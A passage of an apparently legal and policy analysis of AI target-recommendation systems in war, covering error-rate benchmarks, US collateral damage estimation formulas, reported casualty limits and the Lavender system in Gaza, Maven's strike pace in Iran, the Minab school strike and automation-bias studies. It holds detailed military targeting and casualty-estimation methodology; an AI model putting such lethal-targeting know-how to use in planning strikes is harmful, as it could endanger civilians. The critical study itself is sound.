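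Human intelligence officers also make mistakes about a person's status, and the law has always tolerated some of them. Defenders of existing reviews could point to this, but it supports comparing a system's error rate with that of human analysts rather than with that of bombs. A reviewer can reasonably borrow the methods of munitions testing, including trials in realistic conditions and limits on use, without assuming that an error rate acceptable for a fuse is also acceptable for judging who may be killed.

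### Choosing a benchmark

The simplest benchmark would be a fixed ceiling, such as a rule that no more than 5% of approved targets may be wrong. An inspector could check whether a system met it. The ceiling would also stop officials from lowering their standards during a war, when they are under pressure to produce more targets.

But a single figure would be too strict for some attacks and too lenient for others. A 6% risk of error might be tolerable when the suspected target is about to launch a missile at a city, while a 4% risk is hard to defend if the target is a bookkeeper whom the military could safely watch for another week. Officials could also meet the ceiling by defining "fighter" more broadly, and commanders might stop looking for mistakes once the error rate was below 5%.

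Another possible standard would require the system and its operators together to make no more mistakes than trained humans working without it. This benchmark accounts for human weaknesses, which critics of military software sometimes overlook. Heller (2023) includes cognitive biases among the limits of human judgment in war, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why AI must produce more false positives than people. If the software is better than the analysts, rejecting it because it is imperfect would lead to more civilian deaths.

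The main objection is that a system can match the human error rate and still cause more harm. If analysts find ten targets a day and 5% are wrong, they make one mistake every two days. If software helps them find 100 a day at the same error rate, they make five mistakes a day. The comparison also requires a reliable human error rate for the same task, which an armed force may never have measured. Humans may also do the task badly, in which case matching them is not a good reason to approve a system.

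The benchmark closest to Article 57 is the best feasible alternative. The reviewer would compare the system with everything else the military could reasonably do, including using the same software with a higher threshold or an additional check. In the invented city of a million adults, moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 9,000 fighters and 8,730 civilians to the list. The longer list is still 74% correct, so it might satisfy a lenient ceiling on errors. But a reviewer comparing the two thresholds would see that almost half of the added people were civilians and ask whether the military had a safer way to find the added fighters.

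This approach is weak because it depends on what is "feasible". A military that wants hundreds of targets a day can argue that every safer method is too slow. The reviewer, who often works before the war begins, cannot know how a delay will affect a particular battle. The approach would also pass the least bad method available, even if all of them are bad.

A reviewer should therefore mainly test a system against the best feasible alternative, and should also reject any system whose team error rate exceeds a separate ceiling, however useful the system is. Trained humans would be one of the alternatives to compare. Existing law supports both tests, since Article 57 requires feasible precautions and Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks regardless of their military value, but it does not set a figure for the ceiling. A government would have to choose one as a matter of policy, preferably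 a different one for each category of target, before its officers came to depend on the system.

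## Does collateral damage estimation account for a wrongly identified target?

Under US rules, collateral damage estimation begins only after someone has confirmed that the target is lawful, and the estimate is the same whether that person was 99% or 60% sure. If the target is actually a civilian, the estimate leaves out that civilian's death, and the commander weighs the other expected deaths against a military advantage that the strike cannot bring.

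The most detailed public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to the US armed forces. The Pentagon has since replaced it, so some details have probably changed. A Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) syllabus for the course that qualifies analysts cites a version from July 2024.

### From identification to a casualty figure

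Under the 2015 instruction, staff must answer five questions before any strike:

1. Have they positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could they reduce the harm with another weapon or method and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive, and does a higher commander need to decide?

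The first question depends on two checks, target validation and positive identification. Staff validate a target by confirming that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They positively identify it by confirming from its observed characteristics that it is what they think it is. The instruction's examples include visual recognition, electronic signals and biometric data. Staff identify the target while preparing the attack and again just before carrying it out.

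To answer the second question, analysts consult the no-strike list, on which each regional command records hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship and other protected sites. A site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, such as storing weapons. Because the list is incomplete, analysts also search images of the area for other civilian buildings. The images should normally be no more than 90 days old, though a commander can extend this limit to 180 days if nothing seems to have changed. In a city under bombardment, a warehouse could become a shelter for displaced families well within 90 days.

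The analyst then works through up to five levels of estimation:

| Level | What the analyst considers | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The largest danger area of any conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons as a class | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead, fuse and means of delivery | That warhead, or in some cases a smaller one |
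| 4 | The strength of nearby buildings, usually with a delayed fuse | That weapon with tighter restrictions |
| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | An attack within the casualty limit |

At each of the first four levels, the analyst draws a danger area around the target. At levels 1 to 3, a person standing unprotected outside this area should have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Level 4 uses a standard for structural damage, because it assumes that most civilians are indoors. If the area contains no civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can usually stop. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the next level. Van Hoofstat's (2017) slides on targeting give radii of 500, 200, 100 and 20 meters for the four levels. A school 150 meters from the target would then be inside the danger area at levels 1 and 2 but outside it at level 3.

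The danger area includes an allowance for missing the target. The instruction combines the weapon's delivery error with the error in the target's coordinates:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

Each figure is the distance within which 90% of cases fall. If the delivery error is 6 meters and the location error is 8 meters, the total error is 10 meters.

At level 5, the analyst estimates casualties from tables that show how many people usually occupy each type of building by day, at night and during special events:

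casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 where the instruction assumes everyone in the affected area will be hurt and 0.25 where it assumes a quarter will be. Suppose a strike affects 5,000 square feet of an apartment block at the outer edge of the danger area, where the factor is 0.25. If the block has four people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 5 × 4 × 0.25 = 5 casualties. If it has one person per 1,000 square feet by day, the estimate is 1.25, which the analyst rounds up to 2.

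The 2015 instruction compared this estimate with a casualty cut-off set in the rules of engagement. A strike expected to exceed the cut-off at every available time required approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated the decision. In the apartment example, a cut-off of three would permit an attack only during the day. Van Hoofstat's slides include a headquarters where an attack is estimated to cause 250 casualties by day and 12 at night, and the attack is restricted to the night.

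The Pentagon dropped the cut-off in 2018. Defense Daily quotes Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard as saying the military had found such values neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that a number, or something like it, forces commanders to discuss which casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to better outcomes for civilians.

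### Does the estimate assume a valid target?

The 2015 text makes clear that it does. Positive identification is the first step of level 1, but the analyst who makes the estimate only confirms that someone has done it, and stops if nobody has. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), the first level was titled "Target Validation and Initial CDE Assessment". The 2015 version renamed it "Initial Analysis" and reworded the first of the five questions to reflect that identification is not primarily the analyst's job.

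Identification is therefore pass or fail. Targets that staff are 75% and 99% sure about both pass if the responsible officer accepts them, and the level 5 worksheet has no space to record the difference. The method allows for errors in a target's coordinates, and it requires analysts to count people near a target as civilians if they do not know whether those people are voluntary human shields. But the method makes no similar allowance for uncertainty about the target's identity.

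This division of labor makes sense because an expert on blast effects may know nothing about an armed group's membership, and specialists in other fields also make calculations that depend on a colleague's findings. But it is safe only if the commander remembers that the estimate assumes a correct identification. That assumption matters because, according to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification".

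The instruction defines collateral damage as unintentional or incidental harm to people or objects that would not be lawful targets. Harm to a civilian the military attacks by mistake fits this definition, but the calculation leaves it out.

The omission may be much larger when the target is a building. The level 5 worksheet has lines for civilian sites around the target, for human shields, and for targets with both a military and a civilian use, but none for the occupants of a building that staff consider purely military. So if software mistakes an apartment block for a weapons depot and staff accept its recommendation, the analyst would count the neighbors but not the residents, and could estimate zero civilian casualties for a strike that kills everyone inside.

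The French military's doctrine center also presents its collateral damage estimation method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework (CICDE, 2014). Under NATO (2016) targeting doctrine, a commander who can gain a similar advantage from several targets should choose the one with the least risk of collateral damage. The United States entered a reservation to that wording.

An estimate that ignores misidentification could lead a commander who follows the NATO rule to choose the strike with more expected civilian deaths. Suppose staff are 99% sure they have correctly identified one suspect and expect two bystanders to die in the strike. They are 60% sure about another suspect and expect 1.8 bystander deaths. Under the rule, the commander would attack the second suspect because the estimate is lower. But adding the chance of killing a misidentified civilian raises the expected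 civilian deaths to 2.01 for the first strike and 2.2 for the second.

### A thousand strikes

Suppose an armed force carries out 1,000 strikes on individuals over a campaign. Each strike kills its target and is expected to kill two bystanders. The team error rate is 10%, so 100 of the targets are civilians.

The estimates add up to 2,000 civilian deaths, but the true expected total is 2,100 because the 100 misidentified people also die. The 100 mistaken strikes account for 300 of these deaths, those 100 people and 200 bystanders, and bring none of the anticipated advantage. The estimates also imply two civilian deaths for each fighter killed, but the force kills only 900 fighters, so the true ratio is 2,100 ÷ 900, or about 2.3.

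The table shows the results for other error rates:

| Team error rate | Estimated civilian deaths | Expected civilian deaths | Deaths in mistaken strikes | Civilian deaths per fighter killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 30 | 2.03 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 2,100 | 300 | 2.33 |
| 30% | 2,000 | 2,300 | 900 | 3.29 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 5.00 |

The estimated deaths are the same in every row, so a commander who saw only that column could not tell a campaign that mostly killed fighters from one in which half the targets were civilians.

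The example assumes that the number of bystanders does not depend on whether the identification is right, but in practice it might. A fighter may avoid his family because he expects an attack, while a civilian with no reason to hide sleeps at home with his children. Mistaken strikes would then kill more bystanders than correctly targeted ones. A strike can also fail because a correctly identified target has left the building, and the bystanders then die without any of the expected advantage.

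### Adding the chance of error to proportionality

A chance of misidentification affects both sides of the proportionality judgment, the expected civilian harm and the military advantage. Let *p* be the probability that the identification is right, *c* the expected number of bystander deaths, and *A* the advantage of killing the right person. If the strike is certain to kill whoever it is aimed at, then:

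- Expected civilian deaths = *c* + (1 − *p*)
- Expected advantage = *p* × *A*

Dividing both by *p* gives the number of civilian deaths that the commander should compare with the full advantage *A*:

(*c* + 1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If each strike is expected to kill two bystanders and each identification has a 90% chance of being right, strikes would kill about 2.3 civilians for every fighter killed, counting targets wrongly identified as fighters. At 60%, the figure rises to four. A commander who is 60% sure should therefore ask whether killing this fighter would justify four civilian deaths, although the collateral damage estimate shows only two.

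One objection is that this treats harm to a mistaken target as incidental, although distinction and the rule on doubt apply before proportionality does. Like Schmitt and Schauss's sliding scale, the formula alone could justify attacking someone who might be a senior leader but is probably a civilian. Commanders should therefore apply it only to targets that have passed the test for doubt. Discounting the military advantage still makes sense for those targets, because the attack endangers bystanders whether or not the identification is right.

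The calculation also depends on *p*, which nobody knows for a particular person. Military advantage has no unit, so an officer could choose a value for *A* that made almost any strike acceptable, and the calculation would make that choice look more objective than it was.

The formula would also work badly with a strict casualty cut-off. Under the 2015 instruction, analysts round the total up to the next whole number. If they added a 1% chance of misidentification to an estimate of zero, the total would round up to one. With a cut-off of zero, every strike on an individual would then go to a higher commander for approval. This might be desirable for a handful of strikes a month, but at hundreds a day the higher commander would probably approve them with little thought.

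Numerical cut-offs can also change who makes the judgment. Retired Air Force colonel Peter Gersten told Defense Daily that the US cut-offs originated in a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in October 2001. A military lawyer stopped the strike because the people around Omar might have been civilians, though Gersten says they were bodyguards. US Central Command then sought limits agreed in advance, partly so that commanders could answer such objections. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003, and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Gersten thinks it is a mistake to try to quantify proportionality because doing so leaves out the confusion and speed of combat.

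These objections are strong against a formula that decides individual strikes, but weaker against using the same arithmetic to assess a whole target recommendation system. An average error rate describes a group of targets better than it describes any one of them, and a reviewer can calculate the expected deaths in mistaken strikes without assigning a value to military advantage. For individual strikes, showing commanders the confidence in the identification and the main reason for doubt beside the casualty estimate would be enough.

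### Casualty limits in Gaza

Immediately after Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, Israel's military gave mid-ranking officers advance authority to strike a wide range of targets even when a strike risked killing up to 20 civilians, according to a Reuters summary, published by Nukta, of a December 2024 New York Times investigation. Officers could therefore attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbors. The Jerusalem Post's account of the same investigation says officers could previously risk up to five civilian deaths and, rarely, ten.

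Other accounts give somewhat different figures:

- Fortune (2024), summarizing +972's investigation, reports a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative.
- NZ Herald quotes Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, who said that the acceptable ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant.
- Common Dreams, also summarizing the Times, reports that the military allowed more than 100 civilian deaths in some strikes on senior leaders. An order of October 8 let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total.

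According to Country News, the Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after October 7, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. A senior officer told the Times that military leaders changed the rules because they believed Israel faced an existential threat. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the military said it does not carry out strikes when the expected collateral damage is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

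A numerical limit does not by itself violate the proportionality rule. It may determine only which officer can approve a strike, as the American cut-off did, and that officer must still decide whether the expected harm is excessive. But officers may treat the limit as permission. Twenty civilian deaths may be hard to justify in a strike on a junior fighter whom the group can easily replace, even if the officer has the authority to approve it.

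High limits also make misidentification deadlier. If the target is actually a civilian, a strike expected to kill two bystanders would kill three civilians for no military gain, and one expected to kill 20 would kill 21. Twenty was reportedly a ceiling, and many strikes would have had lower estimates, but very deadly strikes were common. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the group documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, though that count does not show how many deaths the officers had expected.

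### Counting civilians by phone

A casualty limit protects people only if the military has a fair idea of who is in the building. Two people told the Washington Post that Israel counted the civilians in an area using data-mining software, which combined image recognition on drone footage with smartphone signals. NZ Herald appears to have republished the Post's investigation. According to Reuters' summary, the Times described the Israeli method of assessing risk as a "crude statistical model".

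Human Rights Watch describes a related system that monitored evacuation from northern Gaza. Journalists who visited a command center in October 2023 saw a map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks, colored by how many residents had left. The system tracked more than a million phones, and officers said the information helped them decide how to act in an area and which weapons to use. If those reports are right, more than half of Gaza's 2.3 million residents did not have a tracked phone of their own.

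In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of an Israeli military website that seemed to belong to systems for monitoring movement and projecting civilian harm. The population figures for 620 blocks matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data. It also warned that locations inferred from cell towers are imprecise, and that power cuts and damage to the phone network made them less accurate. For example, a person whose phone battery has died could appear to have fled.

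An accurate count for a block can still produce a badly wrong estimate for one building. Suppose a block has ten buildings with 40 residents each, and phone data correctly show that 75% of the residents have left. A simple program would estimate ten people in each building. But if the remaining 100 people are all sheltering in the building with the strongest basement, the estimate for that building is too low by a factor of ten. An officer with a limit of 20 could approve a strike on it without knowing that 100 people were inside.

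+972 reported that automated software inaccurately calculated the number of non-combatants in each household, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of its investigation. The Israeli military says its collateral damage assessments comply with the law of armed conflict.

Errors in counting civilians may be connected to errors in identifying targets. If software attributes a civilian's phone to a fighter, it could recommend the civilian as a target and also remove him from the count of civilians in his building. The low casualty estimate would then seem to support the strike, although the same mistake produced both the estimate and the recommendation.

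### Can software make the estimates better?

Militaries used software to estimate collateral damage long before the current target recommendation systems. The 2009 US instruction named two authorized programs, and Defense Daily describes a later one, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which automated more of the process. Such tools can prevent arithmetic mistakes and save time, but a program that applies the written method also keeps the method's assumption that the target is valid.

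Newer software could provide information that the standard method lacks. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a tool that Palantir demonstrated at a 2025 exhibition. The tool searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites. Users choose the radius and the data, but the search always includes the no-strike list. An optional AI function scans videos, photos, social media posts and aid workers' reports for signs of civilians, and the operator confirms or rejects what it finds.

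This could help with a known weakness. The 2015 method does not account for passing cars, pedestrians and other civilians whose presence analysts cannot predict, or for secondary explosions. In March 2017, a US bomb aimed at two snipers in a Mosul building killed more than 100 civilians inside. The Pentagon attributed the deaths to explosives the Islamic State had planted there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know about the civilians. Software that found a recent message about families sheltering in the building might have changed the decision.

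Palantir's tool might also help identify some mistaken targets, because it searches for civilians inside a proposed building as well as near it. Evidence of children in a supposed weapons depot would be a reason to reconsider the identification as well as raise the casualty estimate. Such evidence would be less useful for checking whether a man at home is a fighter, since fighters have children too. Finding nobody is also weak evidence that a building is empty, especially when residents are indoors without working phones.

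Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could help militaries reduce civilian harm, for example by predicting damage to infrastructure more accurately. But she sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time needed to understand who is near a target. If a faster estimate frees up ten minutes, staff could save lives by using them to look for civilians. If they instead use the time to approve another strike, total harm could rise even though each estimate is better.

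The Pentagon could test whether such tools help by comparing predicted casualties with actual ones. Howard told Defense Daily that isolating a single tool's effect was generally impractical because many other factors influence civilian harm. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said the predicted and actual results differed. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, said the military never checked its predictions against actual deaths because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. Investigators would also have to establish who the intended target was. Otherwise, if a strike killed only a misidentified civilian, the prediction would appear perfect because no bystander deaths were expected and none were found.

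## How long do operators spend checking a recommendation?

The best-known figure, 20 seconds, comes from one Israeli officer's description of his work with Lavender. For American forces, the main public figures are the numbers of targets attacked in a given period, which are a poor guide to how long anyone spent on each target.

### The testimony about Lavender

B., the senior officer who told +972 Magazine about attacking at a lower threshold, said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He used the time to confirm that the person was a man, and listening to the person's voice could be enough. The armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so the army assumed that any woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

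B. and the other officers +972 interviewed were describing the first weeks of the war. According to B., staff made fuller checks at first and dropped them once they found that Lavender was usually right. The army gave general permission to adopt the lists about two weeks after October 7, 2023. +972 does not report how long the practice lasted or whether officers other than B. also took about 20 seconds. Its sources, not only B., said that for suspected junior militants, confirming the person's sex was the only human check on Lavender's choice before the air force bombed the house.

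Lack of time does not fully explain such a short check. If B. checked 60 people a day, he spent 20 minutes on them in total, while an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each. He may have had other duties, but the figures suggest that the army thought longer checks were not worth the effort. Another of +972's sources defended that view, saying that an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander, but that with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

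In earlier wars, Israel approved strikes on individuals much more slowly. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that someone was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find out where he lived and when he was at home. Officers could do this for a few dozen commanders but not for tens of thousands of junior members.

Schmitt and Schauss propose a sliding scale under which an attacker needs more certainty about a less valuable target. The army reportedly did the opposite, giving the least scrutiny to junior suspects, whose deaths would bring it the smallest advantage.

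### One reviewer or the whole process?

The 20 seconds covered only one officer's check, which was one of several steps between Lavender's recommendation and the strike. B. said permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", a phrase that *Lavender Unveiled* (Agenjo, 2024) also quotes. Staff also had to add the person to a tracking program such as Where's Daddy?, wait for an alert that he was home, and choose a weapon. These steps could take days.

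There may have been further checks. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott compares the officers' account with one by two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe tools like Lavender as a very preliminary part of the process. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room", and Mimran says these reviewers sometimes reject them.

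For the principle of distinction, the relevant time is the time spent checking whether the man was a fighter. The later steps mostly concern other questions. A collateral damage analyst considers who else is in the building, and a tracking officer checks whether the target has come home. If +972's sources are right, several people could handle a man's file over three days, but only B. spent time, about 20 seconds, considering whether he was a lawful target.

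If Mimran and Dahan are right, B. was doing an early screening, and 20 seconds may have been enough for that, provided that later reviewers looked at the intelligence itself. A lawyer who saw only that an intelligence officer had confirmed the target would be relying on B.'s 20-second check without knowing it. The two accounts could also describe different targets, with senior commanders going through the full process and junior suspects through the short one.

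### What the Israeli military answered

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told +972 that an analyst must independently examine every target. In a longer reply, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called some of the claims "baseless in fact". It said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify that each target meets the legal definitions, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and collateral damage for each one.

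Neither reply mentions how long the checks took. Elliott notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure, and thinks both accounts may be largely accurate, with the military describing how the process is supposed to work and the officers describing how people used the tools under pressure. Officers can spend 20 seconds on each name even when a directive requires an independent examination.

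The accounts conflict about the software. The military denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said. Identifying people this way is prediction in the ordinary sense, so the denial is hard to accept unless the lecture concerned a different system. He also said that people make the final decisions.

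There is no comparable recording of officers reviewing targets. Meyer (2024) noted in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that Fortune could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts. B.'s testimony deserves some weight because he was describing his own work and did not flatter himself. But it is one man's estimate, and nobody has published records that would confirm or refute it.

### What a longer check would cost

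Checking each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list at its peak for 20 seconds would take one officer about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks. At 30 minutes each, it would take 18,500 hours, or almost nine working years. But 100 analysts working eight hours a day could finish the longer checks in just over 23 days. These figures are rough because the list kept changing and +972 does not report how many of the people on it an officer checked.

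Whether the law required the longer check depends partly on what that check would have achieved. Suppose that 10% of the names were wrong, as the army's own sample suggested, and that a 30-minute check would have caught half of the mistakes. The analysts would have removed 1,850 civilians from the list, spending ten hours of work for each one removed. Under Wolf's test for a feasible precaution, it would be difficult to argue that ten hours of an analyst's time outweighs removing a civilian from a list of people to be killed, although a three-week delay in the middle of a war is a more serious drawback.

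A reviewer needs to know what evidence the operators had as well as how long they looked at it. Half an hour, for example, might be enough to read a file and notice that the phone belonged to the suspect's brother, but not to watch a house long enough to see who lives there. If the file contains only the software's score and a voice recording, more time will add little.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

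US forces reportedly selected 1,000 or more targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. According to Just Security, that was ten times the number they could process before Maven. In June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer made a sworn declaration for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The officer said that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to work in Maven that helped US forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

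The pace over the whole campaign was lower, at about 340 targets a day for US forces. Airwars counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets in 40 days, or 425 a day. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. Maven may not have proposed the target in every strike it supported, because it also helps staff choose weapons and follow missions.

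Checking 1,000 targets in one day for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours of work. About 21 people would have to be on duty around the clock, which means 63 people on eight-hour shifts. The table gives the same calculation for the other figures, along with Elliott's figure for the start of Israel's air campaign in Gaza. The counts may not all be based on the same definition of a target.

| Reported pace | Targets per hour | Reviewers on duty for 30 minutes per target |
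|---|---|---|
| US in Iran, 1,000 in the first 24 hours | 42 | 21 |
| US in Iran, 2,000 in 96 hours | 21 | 10 |
| US in Iran, 13,000 in 38 days | 14 | 7 |
| US and Israel in Iran, 17,000 in 40 days | 18 | 9 |
| Israel in Gaza, 3,600 in the first 100 hours | 36 | 18 |

These are small numbers for a large military, so even the fastest pace in the table does not prove that the checks were hasty. Requiring two people to review each target independently would double the number of reviewers, which is still not many. But a US Army corps has used Maven to do its targeting work with only 20 people. If 20 people working twelve hours each had handled 1,000 targets in a day, each target would have received about 14 minutes of staff time, including the time to check it, choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm. The published figures do not include how many people reviewed the Iranian targets.

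### Why pace does not reveal review time

Militaries often prepare targets long before they attack them. An air base or a missile factory stays in the same place for years, so analysts can study it in peacetime. If 50 analysts spent a year preparing 10,000 targets, they could give each one about ten hours. The air force could then strike 1,000 of them on the first day of a war without rushing any reviews. A force that attacked only ten targets a day could still have checked each for just 20 seconds.

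The pace of attacks becomes better evidence about review times as a war goes on, because the targets prepared in advance run out. B. told +972 that his unit finished its targets very quickly. Targets that move, such as missile launchers, also need a new decision about where they are. The number of new targets a force found and attacked in the fifth week would therefore be more useful than the total for the first day.

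Elliott tries to estimate review time from the pace of Israeli strikes in Gaza. The Israeli air force said it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or about 36 an hour. Elliott acknowledges that Israel had probably validated some of them in advance, but thinks proper precautions would still have included an up-to-date collateral damage estimate for each. Mimran estimates that at most 50 lawyers worked on Gaza, and Elliott supposes from this that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time. Each lawyer would then have had less than 17 minutes per target, which Elliott considers too little for diligent review in a country in shock.

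Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a reply to the article. He had reviewed thousands of target files and had sometimes prevented mistakes that would have killed civilians. But he considered a lawyer's review of every file good practice when possible, not a requirement, and thought it unrealistic in large-scale combat. He added that urgent strikes need only a shortened estimate of civilian harm, and strikes to defend troops need no formal one. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza on October 8, so many of the targets were probably not urgent.

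Elliott's argument about urgency is stronger, at least for buildings that were not being used to launch rockets. Cox is right that the number of lawyers does not show how carefully intelligence staff checked the targets. The 3,600 strikes also took place before the army gave general permission to rely on Lavender's lists, so they cannot confirm B.'s account of how officers used the system.

American politicians have begun to consider the subject. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a hearing in Washington that September. Several senators had introduced bills on military AI in May and June, nearly all of which require some form of human control. Just Security points out that the bills don't specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs. A legal minimum review time would be easy to write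 but easy to evade, since an operator could leave a file open for half an hour without reading it.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

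The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the nearly finished report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report was still unpublished on October 23.

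Most of what is known about AI's part in the strike therefore comes from officials who described the unreleased review to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes their account, which was that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. The headline goes further than the officials did, because they listed AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon had published no conclusion. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

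David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this does little to settle AI's role, because a person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on the software by approving a mistaken recommendation without examining it.

Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date. If so, the software may have processed its data correctly and still recommended a school as a target, because the data described the site as it used to be. A new satellite image or a conversation with whoever gave the warning might have revealed the mistake, but studying the old image for another half hour would not have.

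The case also shows a danger in preparing targets early. The missiles struck on the opening day of the war, so analysts had probably prepared the target beforehand and may have spent hours on it. Even a careful check can be useless if the building's use changes before the strike. The 2015 American instruction on collateral damage set a 90-day limit on images to address this risk. For a target prepared in advance, when analysts last checked it may matter more than how long they spent.

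### Somalia before and after Maven

Because review times are secret, researchers have looked at the results of strikes for signs that faster targeting leads to more mistakes. The most detailed attempt is Shabibi's comparison of alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars, which has tracked these strikes since 2007, published the comparison jointly with The Intercept in November 2026. The table uses the figures that Bot Mutiny reports, with deaths per strike calculated from them.

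| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect deadlier strikes. The rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose, which includes finding more targets and speeding up the work. The figures do not include the number of reviewers, but if it stayed the same, reviewers had less than half as much time for each strike as before.

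The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). With so few cases, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

The main rival explanation is the looser strike rules for Somalia that President Trump reportedly approved in March 2017. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until that June, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely.

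The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones. Comparing only the last nine months of that period with the two years after it would separate the effects of the rules and the software somewhat better. But it would leave fewer strikes to compare and still not show which strikes involved AI.

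In the Intercept version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article does not include a response from the Pentagon.

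## Do human checkers catch the machine's mistakes?

The experimental evidence is mixed. In one pair of studies, people usually changed their answer when a robot's advice contradicted it, even though the advice was random. Officer cadets in other experiments followed wrong advice much less often or gave it little attention. Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily on a machine's advice than on a human's. None of these results shows what share of a system's mistakes trained analysts would notice in their normal work, which is the figure a legal reviewer most needs.

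### Students and volunteers

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They ran the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

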